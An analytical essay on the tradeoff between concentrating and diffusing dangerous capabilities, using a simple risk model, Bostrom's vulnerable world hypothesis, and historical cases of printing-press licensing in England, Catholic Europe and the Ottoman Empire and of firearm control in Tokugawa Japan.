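# Concentrating or spreading dangerous capability: historical technologies and access to AI

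## The danger of many holders and the danger of few

Some technologies can do great harm when many people have them, and give great power to whoever has them alone. Governments have faced this problem with printing presses, firearms, encryption, satellite navigation, nuclear technology and synthetic DNA, and now face it with artificial intelligence (AI). Most have ended up somewhere between keeping the technology for themselves and letting anyone have it.

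*Concentration* means that one or a few holders can use a capability and can keep others from using it. *Diffusion* is the spread of a capability to many holders whom no single authority can stop. A *middle position* is any arrangement between monopoly and free distribution, such as a permit system or a weaker version for the public. Most middle positions need a *control point*, which is a material, machine, supplier or service that people must have access to in order to get or use the capability, and to which somebody can refuse access. The control points for a handgun include the factory, the shop and the cartridge. Some capabilities, such as spreading a rumour, have no control point.

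If enough people hold a dangerous capability, at least one of them will be malicious, deluded or careless, and if one person's act can hurt everybody, the good conduct of the rest won't prevent the harm. Concentration is dangerous because the holder can use the capability against people who have no way to fight back. This can happen even if the holder starts out with good intentions, since offices change hands and powers acquired for one purpose tend to be used for others.

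A ban would avoid both dangers, but it would also block legitimate uses. These technologies are *dual-use*, meaning they can be used for both legitimate and harmful purposes, often with the same skill. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2017) argues that learning to cure a genetic disease also means learning to cause one.

### A small model with invented numbers

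Suppose a million people hold some tool, and each has a one-in-a-million chance, in any given year, of causing a catastrophe with it. Call the chance p and the number of holders n. One holder gets through the year harmlessly with probability 1 − p. If the holders act independently, all of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

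With these numbers it comes to about 63%. Each holder is extremely unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but the chance of getting through two years without one is only about 14%.

If a single holder has the tool instead, with a 2% chance each year of abusing the position, the same formula works with years in place of people. Over 30 years the chance of abuse is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. So a sole holder who is 20,000 times less trustworthy than the average member of the crowd still looks safer than the crowd as a whole. The two arrangements break even at roughly 20,000 holders, and with fewer than that the crowd is safer. All of these figures are made up. Nobody knows p to within a factor of ten for any technology worth worrying about, and an error of that size would move the break-even point by about the same factor.

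Sotos applied this formula to a real head-count while asking why the galaxy seems so quiet. He approximates a civilization's median survival time, in years, as 0.7 divided by n × p. To estimate n, he searched PubMed, an index of the biomedical literature, and found about 180,000 names that had appeared on five or more papers about genetic techniques within eight years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) assumes that each of them has a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a civilization-ending plague, which gives a median of 3.8 years. That probability is a guess, and Sotos grants that far fewer than 180,000 people actually engineer organisms.

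A second calculation in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* is more useful for policy. If 2,755 holders each have a one-in-a-million annual chance, the median time is 251 years. If just one of them has a 15% chance instead, it falls to 4.2 years. A vetting system that catches that one holder would therefore reduce the risk far more than a programme that makes all the others slightly more careful.

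Among other simplifications, the formula treats holders as independent. Real holders read the same news, copy one another's crimes and live through the same wars. Suppose that in half of all years nobody is tempted to cause a catastrophe, and in the other half each of the million holders has a two-in-a-million chance of causing one. Each holder's average yearly chance is unchanged, but the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe drops from 63% to about 43%, because the catastrophes are concentrated in the bad years.

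Other holders can also defend themselves. How much this helps depends on the *offence-defence balance*, which is how much a capability helps attackers compared with defenders. Sotos accounts for defence by reducing n, since a person whose attack would fail does not count as a holder. He is not hopeful about defence against plagues, which takes more than inventing a vaccine. Doctors must notice the outbreak and identify the agent, and then someone must develop, test, manufacture and distribute the remedy, all before the disease becomes established.

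Holders also check one another, which matters most for the 2% figure. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2005), argued that totalitarian states are weakest at the moment of succession. A regime that competes with freer countries must let its future leaders learn from those countries or fall behind them, and this learning tends to undermine their faith in the regime. Without rivals, this weakness disappears. A sole holder's yearly chance of abuse therefore probably rises as its monopoly becomes more complete.

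The formula also leaves out benefits. It counts only losses, so the policy that minimises them is always n = 0, which would rule out presses and gene therapy. It also treats every catastrophe as the same size, although the harms from a misused rifle and a misused pathogen differ by many orders of magnitude. Some harms are also irreversible, including the worst case of concentration. In a 2005 Econlib post, Caplan argued that if future totalitarians could learn from history how to prolong their rule indefinitely, totalitarianism would rank among the most important catastrophes to prevent. In a 2008 post there, he put the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and then last a thousand more at 5%. He called the figure a guess and said he had never lost a night's sleep over it.

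### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest argument for central control in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and humanity cannot put a ball back.

His main illustration is "easy nukes". Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Suppose physics had turned out otherwise, and anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. The method couldn't be kept secret, because other physicists would rediscover it and some would talk. Confiscating the materials would also fail, because glass and metal are everywhere. Only a tiny fraction of people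 would want to destroy a city, but in a population of billions that would still be many people.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that some actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so would badly harm them. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable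 to be confident that it is false.

He does not consider a small number of holders safe either. In a scenario he calls "safe first strike", only a few states have the weapon, but whichever strikes first survives, and mutual fear pushes them towards war. So a few holders could fight one another as well as rule everybody else.

He thinks milder remedies are inadequate for the worst cases. Deterrence does nothing to people who accept their own deaths. Reducing the number of such people helps less than one would expect. He suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from widely available weapons of mass destruction by only 5% or 10%. The invented model gives a similar result when n × p is large. With ten million holders and p at one in a million, halving p lowers the yearly chance of catastrophe from almost 100% to about 99%.

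The remaining option is policing that can stop nearly every attempt in advance, combined with global governance strong enough that no country becomes a safe haven. Bostrom sketches a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyzes the feeds, and officers look into anything suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He argues for thinking about such a system early because a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond, which is too little time to build a surveillance network.

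The obvious objection to this cure is that it creates the second danger, that of few holders. Bostrom concedes this, and calls a system built in advance and left on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". He replies that designers could require several independent parties to consent before anyone sees the data, and that a system built by well-meaning people in calm times might forestall a worse one built in a panic. Both are possible, but he offers no example of either, and one of his own footnotes gives a reason to distrust central control. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases, so the state's monopoly had passed into new hands without being broken.

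Central control might also increase the danger it is meant to prevent. Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, describes a vicious circle in which surveillance leads to totalitarianism, totalitarianism radicalizes more people, and the apocalyptic residual grows. In terms of the model, a policy that halves n but doubles p gains nothing. The mechanism is plausible, but his main example is a character in a Chinese science-fiction novel, so the size of the effect is unknown. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, raise the political concern that whoever secures "humanity" also gets to decide what humanity is and what threatens it, and that a dominant power can present its own interests as everyone's. Caplan, writing at Econlib, says more bluntly that countries that unite against a threat should consider whether the union is the greater threat.

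Other critics doubt the premise. The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing small groups becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs or computers. He added that extreme cases are a poor basis for law. The essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that dangerous technologies can have a range of antidotes, and that one invention can change the risk from another.

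Much of this dispute depends on the offence-defence balance. A forum post about advanced AI, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, accepts that ordinary people can safely have defensive tools such as cryptography, but argues that a single cheap weapon with no defence against it is enough to make monopoly the only safe arrangement. A reader replied that the weak need some power to hurt the strong, and that the masses began to count in politics because a peasant with a gun could kill a knight. The reply is persuasive for guns, which a person can aim, but much less so for a contagious disease, which would also threaten the peasant's own village.

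Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a good argument for extreme measures against one kind of technology, which is cheap and hugely destructive, has no defence against it, and is made from things everybody already owns. His "easy nukes" scenario is frightening largely because nobody could control access to the materials. Real nuclear weapons need fissile material, which can be controlled, so in their case his reasoning supports guarding the material much more than it supports watching everyone.

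### Kinds of middle position

Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories, licences for amateur biology, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of each buyer owning a synthesis machine. There are at least six kinds of middle position, which differ in what the user gets and what the controlling party keeps.

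| Kind | What users get | What the controlling party keeps | Usual way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing of holders | The full capability, with a permit | The power to grant and withdraw permits | Unlicensed makers, smuggling |
| Screening at a supplier | The full capability, order by order | The power to refuse an order | A supplier who does not screen, or equipment for making the product at home |
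| Weakened public version | A limited capability, for everyone | The full-strength version | Users restore or rebuild the missing strength |
| Spare key for the authorities | The full capability, but open to official access | A way to look inside | Products without a spare key, theft of the key |
| Sharing in return for inspection | Peaceful uses, for those who admit inspectors | The right to check, and often the harmful uses | Hidden work, or leaving the agreement |
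| Delayed release | The full capability, later | A head start | Someone else invents it first |

These measures change different parts of the model. Licensing lowers n, and if the test works it lowers p too. Cutting the million holders to 10,000 without changing p would reduce the yearly chance of catastrophe from 63% to about 1%, though the chance over 30 years would still be 26%. Screening blocks particular purchases without reducing the number of customers. A weakened version limits how much harm each misuse can do. A spare key leaves users with the full capability and relies on catching misuse, which makes the key a concentrated and very attractive target. Inspection gives holders a reason to cooperate, because they lose something valuable if they are caught cheating.

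Delay doesn't change the eventual values of n and p, so its value depends on what people do with the extra time. To judge how much delay is enough, Sotos proposes comparing the time it takes for the risk to accumulate with the time needed to develop a defence. With 10,000 holders at one in ten million each a year, the cumulative risk reaches 1% after about ten years. If the defence needs twenty years, a two-year delay would not help much. Bostrom also sees an opportunity in a technology's early years, when only specialists with particular equipment can use it and careful hiring in a few laboratories can still make a real difference.

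Every middle position also carries some of the danger of few holders, because whoever issues the permits or holds the key can use that power for other ends. A licensing office that protects the public can also protect incumbent firms or the government's reputation. Judging an arrangement therefore requires answering four questions. Did the authorities control a machine, a material, a piece of knowledge, or only the quality of a service? At what point did they control it, and could users bypass that point? Who gained safety, money or political power? What eventually weakened the arrangement: a cheaper substitute, a foreign supplier, a leak, a court, or officials who stopped enforcing it?

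## Licensing the printing press in England, Catholic Europe and the Ottoman Empire

Printing with movable type spread across Europe from about 1450, and within a century popes, kings, universities and guilds were all trying to control it. They wanted presses to print their own laws, prayer books and school grammars, but they feared that cheap pamphlets could weaken people's faith and loyalty. In 1662, Charles II of England had his secretary of state tell the House of Commons that the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" had helped cause the civil war that overthrew his father (Deazley, 2008, *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*).

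Governments had almost no way to control the copying of books by hand, since anyone who could write could do it in any room. Printing was easier to control because it required a bulky, expensive press, a large stock of metal type and workers with years of training. In England, the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* regulated all three. Carpenters, smiths and founders had to notify the printers' guild before building a press, forging its ironwork or casting type, as did anyone who knowingly let a cellar to a printer. The Act also required master printers to hire unemployed journeymen, because Parliament believed that men without regular work did much of the "secret Printing in corners".

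### A guild that policed its own trade

Henry VIII forbade unlicensed printing in 1538. In 1557 his daughter Mary I gave a royal charter to the Stationers' Company of London, a guild dating from 1403 that originally brought together scribes, illuminators, bookbinders and booksellers. Under the charter, only the company's members and people with a special grant from the Crown could print in England.

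The company then used this monopoly to create property rights in books. A member who wanted to print a book obtained a licence from the company's wardens and entered the title in its register. He alone could then print it, indefinitely, and he could sell the right or leave it to his heirs. The company's court fined offenders, such as Robert Caley, who paid four shillings in December 1557 for printing without the wardens' licence. Authors were not members, so they could not hold the right.

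Many historians have read the charter as a bargain in which the Crown gave the stationers a monopoly in return for watching the press. Mary's preamble, which complains of heretical and seditious books, supports this reading. Deazley doubts it in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557* (2008). The guild had been asking for a charter since at least 1542, and Mary still felt the need to issue a new proclamation against heretical books the year after granting it. Her Protestant successor, Elizabeth I, confirmed the charter in nearly the same words, including its commitment to Catholic doctrine, which suggests that nobody took the wording very seriously. The guild's register also gives reason for doubt, since church authorities had approved only 3% of the books entered in the 1560s and 7% in the 1570s, although the share reached 42% in the 1580s. Elizabeth censored mostly through treason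 laws and proclamations against particular books.

The bargain is easier to see in the 1580s. By then royal grants had given about ten stationers the sole right to print the best-selling books, including Bibles, law books, almanacs and the ABC, while well over a hundred other London printers barely made a living printing ballads. Some of the excluded printers turned to piracy. Their leader, John Wolfe, insisted that anyone could lawfully print any lawful book, even if the queen forbade it, and went to prison for it. He later acknowledged his error, and the Stationers' Company admitted him and gave him a share in the ABC.

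In May 1586 the privileged stationers petitioned the Privy Council to keep their monopolies. Deazley's *Commentary on Star Chamber Decree 1586* (2008) traces how they combined a commercial argument with a political one. The first printer of a book pays the author and other costs, they argued, so if rivals could copy it freely, nobody would print anything new. They added that if every man could print, heresy and treason would spread, whereas "knowne men" could be trusted. Seven weeks later the Star Chamber, a royal court, gave them most of what they wanted:

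- Every owner of a press had to register it with the company.
- Nobody could set up a press outside London, except at Oxford and Cambridge.
- Owners of recently built presses had to leave them idle until the number of printers fell to a level that the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London thought fit.
- The company's wardens could seize an illegal press and have it sawn to pieces or battered at a forge.

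This let the Crown police printing at little expense. The stationers knew every workshop in London and lost money when somebody pirated a book they owned, such as an almanac, but they lost nothing when somebody printed a heretical pamphlet that nobody owned. The wardens sometimes licensed books that the authorities later condemned, including some that the bishops ordered burnt in 1599. The historian Cyndia Clegg, whom Deazley cites, estimates that officials tried to suppress fewer than 1% of the books that English presses issued between 1603 and 1625. That could mean that printers had learned to avoid trouble, or that hardly anyone was checking.

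### The Licensing Act of 1662

Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, on the eve of the civil war, which ended the court's controls on printing. News pamphlets appeared within months. Successive governments issued new licensing orders, and by the late 1650s only two newsbooks were still being published under licence, both with Oliver Cromwell's approval. After the monarchy returned, Parliament rebuilt the old system by statute, declaring no remedy surer than "reducing and limiting the number of Printing Presses".

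Under the Act, an official with authority over a book's subject had to approve the manuscript. The Lord Chancellor or the chief justices approved law books, the secretaries of state approved history and politics, and the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London approved nearly everything else, from theology to medicine. The official kept a copy so that the printer could not alter the text afterwards. The title then went into the Stationers' register.

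Parliament limited the printing trade to 20 master printers and four type founders, not counting the king's and the universities' printers. A master could keep two presses, or three if he had held high office in the company, so the ordinary trade had somewhere between 40 and 60 presses for the whole country. Each master also pledged £300 as security that he would print nothing unlicensed, and had to put his name on whatever he printed. A first offence barred him from the trade for three years, and a second barred him for life.

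Imported books had to come through London, where a scholar and a member of the company opened the packages. English books printed abroad were illegal. The rewards again went to people with a commercial stake, since half the fine for a pirated book went to whoever owned the right to print it.

Even so, the government no longer relied on the guild alone. Royal messengers now shared the power to search, and in 1663 Charles made Roger L'Estrange Surveyor of the Press. L'Estrange believed the stationers themselves were undermining the controls, and he quarrelled with them until he left the post in 1688.

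The Act also had an expiry date, initially only two years away. Parliament renewed it until 1679, let it lapse, and revived it in 1685. When it came up again in 1695, a Commons committee recommended renewal, but the full House refused. The Lords put the Act back into the renewal bill, the Commons sent them a list of objections, and on 18 April the Lords gave way.

Few of those objections concerned freedom of speech. Much of their substance came from the philosopher John Locke, whose friend Edward Clarke carried them to the Lords. Locke mentioned the "liberty to print" in a 1694 memorandum, but he directed most of his anger at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers". He complained that its monopoly over the Greek and Roman classics produced badly printed, overpriced books. The Commons also focused on restraint of trade, though they added that the Act had failed in its purpose and that the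 common law could already punish seditious writers. The Stationers' monopoly had paid for enforcement, but it also created the opposition that ended licensing.

### Liability after publication

After 1695 English printers no longer needed permission to print, but they could still go to prison for what they printed. A licenser can stop a text before anyone else reads it and without proving anything, while a prosecutor has to find the author or printer and persuade a court, usually after the text is in circulation. The distinction between licensing and prosecution came up again three centuries later, when American judges had to decide whether publishing encryption code was protected speech.

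The stationers had lost their property rights when the censorship ended, and they lobbied to replace them. In 1710 Parliament passed the Statute of Anne, the world's first copyright law. It gave the owner of a new book the sole right to print it for 14 years, after which the right returned to the author, if still living, for 14 more. Books already in print got a single term of 21 years. Deazley's *Commentary on the Statute of Anne 1710* (2008) stresses that anybody, including authors, could now own these rights. For the first time since 1557, the law protected printers' investments without restricting who could print.

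The government found other ways to discourage publications it disliked. From 1711 it taxed newspapers and pamphlets, and the author, printer and publisher of a longer pamphlet lost their copyright if nobody paid the duty. In 1743 Parliament made it a crime to sell newspapers on unstamped paper. Such a tax raises the price of cheap political print without officials having to read it.

### The Index of Forbidden Books

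The Catholic Church put more effort into banning particular books than into limiting the number of presses. Popes had condemned individual works since the late fifteenth century, and in the 1540s Catholic authorities began to publish lists of forbidden authors and titles. The University of Paris issued the first formal index in 1544, and Louvain followed in 1546. The first Roman Index came out in 1559 and condemned about a thousand works. More than half contained nothing against religion and were listed only because their authors had left the faith. After protests from printers and booksellers, a papal commission produced a revised version in 1564.

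The papacy considered its Index binding everywhere, but in practice the Index's force depended on local rulers. Bavaria and Portugal adopted the 1564 rules by royal edict, France mostly refused them, and the Spanish Inquisition kept its own list.

To find out whether the lists worked, Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), in *Freedom of the Press?*, linked the sixteenth-century indexes to a catalogue of about 710,000 editions printed in Europe up to 1650. The indexes named 2,118 different authors, who accounted for 13.5% of those editions. A simple comparison of printing before and after a ban would mislead, because interest in any author can fade. Becker and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences design. They measured how the printing of forbidden authors changed after an index appeared, and subtracted the change for authors whom it did not name:

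effect = (forbidden after − forbidden before) − (others after − others before)

They did this for each author and decade in each city within 500 kilometres of the place that issued the index. They adjusted for each author's usual popularity, each city's usual output and the general trend in each decade.

Before the Paris index, an author it would later ban had about a 2.3% chance of being printed in a given city in a given decade. The index lowered that chance by 1.5 percentage points, or about two-thirds. The Louvain index lowered it by about half, and the Venetian index of 1549 by nearly three-quarters. Becker and colleagues found no clear effect in Portugal, and they treat the tiny estimate for Spain as no effect. The Spanish index probably made no difference because the Inquisition had already been frightening printers there for decades.

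Printing of the two groups of authors had moved in parallel in the decades before most of the indexes, which is good evidence that the bans caused the fall. The exception is the Roman Index, where printing of the banned authors was already slightly more likely beforehand and the estimated effect is weaker. Some of the measured drop may come from printers replacing forbidden authors with permitted ones, which would widen the gap between the groups.

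Indexes usually had larger effects inside the issuing authority's territory. The Munich index of 1582 cut the chance of printing by 1.2 percentage points inside its own jurisdiction and by an insignificant 0.2 points elsewhere. But the Paris index seems to have reduced printing beyond the French border as well, so Becker and colleagues go too far in concluding that indexes worked only where they had legal force. The later indexes had no measurable effect on the printing of Protestant authors. By then those authors had plenty of printers in Protestant towns, where Catholic officials had no authority.

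Forbidden books could then travel back. According to older histories, the Paris trade lost business to Lyon and Montpellier, where the theologians could not enforce their rules, and to Holland. Some printers in northern Italy had once issued Luther's works, but these increasingly came from Protestant towns to the north-east. Paolo Sarpi, a Venetian friar, published a hostile history of the Council of Trent under a pen name in London in 1619. Venetian officials searched the customs house and the bookshops, fined dealers and burned the forbidden books they found.

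A rival jurisdiction helps readers only if somebody can get the books across the border, and smuggling did not always succeed. Reading Religion's book review *Church, Censorship and Reform in the Early Modern Hapsburg Netherlands* mentions two Antwerp printers who knew the Spanish market well but still could not get round the tighter censorship of the late 1550s.

### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

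The Ottomans appear to have restricted printing the most. They adopted new military technology quickly but waited almost three centuries to approve printing in Ottoman Turkish, which they wrote in Arabic script. In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III approved a press in Istanbul under the scholar İbrahim Müteferrika. Jewish printers had been working in the empire in Hebrew script since long before then.

Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, argue that the Ottoman delay in allowing printing protected the sultans' tax revenue. Subjects are cheaper to tax when they believe their ruler has a right to rule. In the Ottoman Empire much of that belief depended on religious authorities, whose influence mass printing would have undermined, so a sultan who allowed it stood to lose more revenue than he gained. European rulers had less to lose because their churches' power to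 legitimise them had been weakening for over a century before the press arrived. In this account, the sultans sanctioned printing in the eighteenth century because they had found other sources of legitimacy.

The theory explains why a government might welcome cannon and resist books, and it fits the English evidence reasonably well, since English monarchs limited printing but also used and profited from it. But the theory rests on a single empire that changed its policy once, and much else about that empire changed over the same three centuries.

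In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, the historian Kathryn Schwartz (2017) questions the familiar story that two sultans banned print outright, one in the fifteenth century and one in the sixteenth. She argues that the surviving sources do not support it. She traces the story to early modern Europeans, who in her view were looking for a reason why Ottomans had failed to behave like them. Nineteenth-century Ottomans picked it up from them, followed by twentieth-century historians. Asking why the Ottomans were "late" assumes that everyone should have wanted presses as soon as they existed.

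Schwartz's argument does not completely refute Coşgel and colleagues, because a government can discourage a trade without banning it. But events after 1727 count against any explanation that depends mainly on permission. The sultan's decree listed as many as ten benefits of printing and predicted that books would become numerous, but they did not. According to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*, printing in the empire's Turkish- and Arabic-speaking parts began in earnest only in the nineteenth century. In Cairo, the first Ottoman city with a lasting print culture, the government was printing from the 1820s and private firms from the 1850s, alongside a long-established manuscript industry. If readers were content with manuscripts and scribes could supply them, few people would have bought a press even if the law allowed it.

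The same doubt applies to estimates of how much harm the delay did. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development* summarises research arguing that the late spread of printing lowered education in former Ottoman lands. The empire had far fewer presses than the rest of Europe in 1700. But low literacy also reduces demand for printed books, so the shortage of presses could be a cause or an effect of low education.

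### Growth, learning and religious conflict

Better numbers exist for the rest of Europe. Becker and colleagues cite the economist Jeremiah Dittmar's 2011 finding that cities with a press in the 1400s grew 60% faster than otherwise similar cities. Printers may have chosen cities that were about to prosper anyway. Dittmar tried to account for this by using each city's distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg had his workshop. Cities near Mainz tended to get presses earlier for reasons that had little to do with their prospects. This makes it more believable that presses caused the growth, as long as being near Mainz did not help cities grow in some other way.

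The evidence that censorship slowed growth is much weaker. Becker and colleagues report that cities which raised their share of forbidden books after 1550 had larger populations in 1600. But cities that chose to defy the Church probably differed in other ways from cities that chose to obey. The published formula also subtracts the later share from the earlier one, which would reverse the result. Becker and colleagues also found that Catholic cities in the Holy Roman Empire that printed more forbidden books attracted more people who became famous. This too is a correlation, and a lively city could easily attract both scholars and daring printers.

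In *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (2023), Blasutto and de la Croix tried to measure how much censorship harmed learning. The median published scholar at an Italian university or academy had 93 publications in 1470–1539, counting every later edition, and 27 in 1680–1749. In Britain and Ireland the median rose from 77 to 137. In Blasutto and de la Croix's model, each generation draws ideas from the books the last one left behind, and printers choose between orthodox and unorthodox work. Suppressing 18% of unorthodox books in the model cuts the share of unorthodox authors from 52% to 29% over two centuries.

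In a simulation without censorship, average log publications per scholar were 43% higher, an effect almost four times that of Italy's economic decline. The figure is on a logarithmic scale, so it does not mean 43% more books. About half of the loss came from talented people moving into safer subjects, which a list of banned titles would not reveal. Nobody can observe Italy without censorship, so the 43% estimate is only as reliable as the model's assumptions about how ideas spread.

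Printing also produced propaganda that fed the religious wars, and the authorities were right that it could spread a revolt. The economist Jared Rubin, who also worked on the Ottoman study, found in 2014 that cities with a press by 1500 were significantly more likely to adopt the Reformation, using distance from Mainz as Dittmar did. Around 1517, authors whom Catholic authorities would later forbid wrote about 60% of everything printed in the German cities that became Protestant. One historian attributes the failure of the Bohemian reformer Jan Hus, a century before Luther, partly to the lack of a printing press to spread his ideas.

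None of these studies estimates how many deaths printing caused. Such an estimate would be hard to make, because a pamphlet harms people only when many readers act on it, and those readers usually have other grievances as well. This reliance on readers also makes a press very different from the cheap weapons in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, since one printer could not destroy a city on his own. The Reformation itself might count as a harm or a benefit of printing, depending on whether a Catholic bishop or a Lutheran pastor was judging.

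## Firearms in Tokugawa Japan and machine guns in the United States

Unlike a pamphlet, a gun harms people directly, though usually only a few at a time. Governments have therefore worried about who owns guns and how fast one person can shoot. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1868, officials supervised gunsmiths and licensed villagers to use guns against animals. In the United States, most guns have remained easy to buy, but the government has kept a register of machine guns since 1934 and closed it to new civilian weapons in 1986.

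### Japan's civil wars and the sword hunt of 1588

In 1543 a storm brought Portuguese traders to Tanegashima, an island in the far south of Japan. Its lord bought two of their matchlock muskets and ordered a local swordsmith to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a short account from the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism (MLIT). Some historians think pirates had already brought guns from Southeast Asia. Japan was in the middle of a century of civil war, and within two years of the Portuguese visit, smiths in three other places were making muskets. When Japan invaded Korea in 1592, gunners made up about 30% of its forces.

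In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, the warlord who was unifying Japan, ordered peasants to hand over their weapons. The first article of his "sword hunt" edict lists swords, bows, spears and firearms. The second mentions only swords, and officials collected mostly swords. Their list from Kaga province has 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords, 160 spears and no guns. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun*, draws on Japanese historians to argue that Hideyoshi mainly wanted to make class differences visible. Samurai could wear a long and a short sword together, and peasants could not. Other orders from his government let peasants keep guns to hunt boar, deer and other pests.

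### Gunsmiths, licences and village checks

The Tokugawa family took power after defeating a coalition of rival lords, many of whom kept their lands and armies, so the new government had good reason to watch the gun trade. In 1607 it made Nagahama the only authorised centre for guns and gunpowder, although smiths in the port of Sakai carried on under similar supervision. Nagahama's smiths could not travel to other provinces or share their methods, and they had to report to Edo (now Tokyo) before selling a gun. As orders shrank, some left to find other work. The government then paid the smiths a stipend whether or not they made anything, so that they would have no reason to make guns for anyone else.

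Skilled gunsmiths were few, which made it easier to control guns through them. Around 1625 Nagahama had four master gunsmith families and forty ordinary ones. Sakai produced 3,883 guns in 1653 but only about 500 a year by 1700, or far fewer by some counts.

Officials also began to register the guns villagers already had. In 1657 they limited guns in the region around Edo to hunting and scaring animals away from crops, and in 1661 they ordered local lords to license hunters there and confiscate other guns. In the 1680s, under the shogun Tsunayoshi, similar rules spread to the rest of the country. A licence was a wooden tag. Farmers' guns nominally belonged to their lord, who lent them for a season or a year.

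Lords kept the gun registers, but villages did most of the daily work of controlling guns. Villagers sealed unused guns and reported repairs. Enomoto describes a village that refused to renew one man's permission because his neighbours thought him selfish, and gave the gun to somebody they trusted. The neighbours had known him all his life, so they could judge his character in a way that a modern licensing office cannot.

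The confiscations were also real. A survey of the Kishū domain counted about 7,000 licensed guns and another 8,013 that officials had taken away.

### Perrin's claim that Japan gave up the gun

Most English-language writing on the subject goes back to *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), a short book by Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College. Perrin argued that Japan probably had more and better guns than any European country by 1600, then went back to the sword, and was almost free of guns for over two hundred years after 1637. He attributed this largely to the samurai, who hated facing peasants who could quickly learn to shoot and kill an expert swordsman. He concluded that a society can decide to stop using a technology, an idea that appealed to people worried about nuclear weapons. Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, a review in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, already doubted that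 an episode from a closed feudal society at peace could prove so much.

Later research has undermined the history itself. In a 2009 article on the "social life" of firearms, the historian David Howell found from village records that guns were surprisingly common in the countryside around Edo. For most of the period, people regarded them as farm tools. In the village of Sanbagawa, local officials preparing for an inspection in 1839 counted 94 guns, then found six more on a recount. One estimate puts 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation across Japan, but it is based on the number of samurai, so the true figure could be much higher.

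Enomoto gives similar figures for other regions. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and samurai had 200. On Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the number rose to 586 by 1836. Gun production in Sakai peaked in the 1650s, half a century after the date Perrin gives for Japan's turn away from guns.

Perrin was still right that something unusual had happened. Japanese guns hardly improved for two centuries. Flintlocks, which are more convenient to fire than matchlocks, had reached the country by 1643 but were never widely adopted. Most importantly, the Japanese kept their guns but mostly stopped using them against one another, both in war and in private quarrels. This is a different achievement from the one Perrin described, and arguably more useful to study.

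### Why the controls lasted, and who gained

Fear of punishment was one reason. In 1610 the government threatened to kill everyone in any village whose people used guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Enomoto reports that villages with hundreds of weapons avoided fighting each other because of this threat. Peace also reduced the demand for weapons, since villagers could now take a boundary dispute to a court and rely on their lord to deal with bandits. Japan faced few foreign threats, and from the 1630s the shoguns restricted overseas trade so tightly that a discontented lord could not easily import guns.

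The shogunate gained the most from restricting firearms, because its rivals could not openly rearm. Local lords also gained, since farmers needed their permission to use guns to protect crops. Samurai turned marksmanship into a martial art with its own secret scrolls and carried guns in processions, so guns became a symbol of the status they had once threatened. Much of the burden fell on gunsmiths, many of whom went into debt or left the trade.

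The controls were weakening before any foreign fleet arrived. Approved smiths could not legally meet rural demand, so villagers bought "hidden guns" from unapproved ones. The number of landless people was growing, and some joined armed gangs. In the late 1830s inspectors found hidden guns in 498 villages around Edo and mostly registered them without punishing the owners. Howell found that villagers increasingly thought of their guns as weapons again from the 1840s.

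Foreign pressure then made the old guns useless for defending the country. After Britain defeated China in the Opium War of 1839–42, Japanese reformers began to teach Western gunnery, and in 1853 an American squadron under Matthew Perry arrived to demand that Japan open its ports. In 1855 the shogunate planned to make 10,000 Western-style muskets, but these soon became outdated too. The historian Hoya, of the University of Tokyo, cites a trial in which 20 men fired 200 shots at a large target from each of several distances. At 400 yards, muskets hit it 4.5% of the time and the new Minié rifles 52.5%. In the Satsuma domain in 1865, an 11-year-old boy with an American rifle put bullets halfway through a metal target at 200 yards, while a matchlock master and his best pupils mostly missed it.

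The shogunate was too weak to rearm the country alone, so it had to let the lords buy weapons as well. Satsuma bought about 6,600 guns through Nagasaki in 1867 and 1868. *The Global Weapons Trade and the Meiji Restoration* (Hellyer and Fuess, 2020) describes how foreign merchants supplied several sides at once. Satsuma and its ally Chōshū then led the forces that defeated the shogunate's supporters in the civil war of 1868–69.

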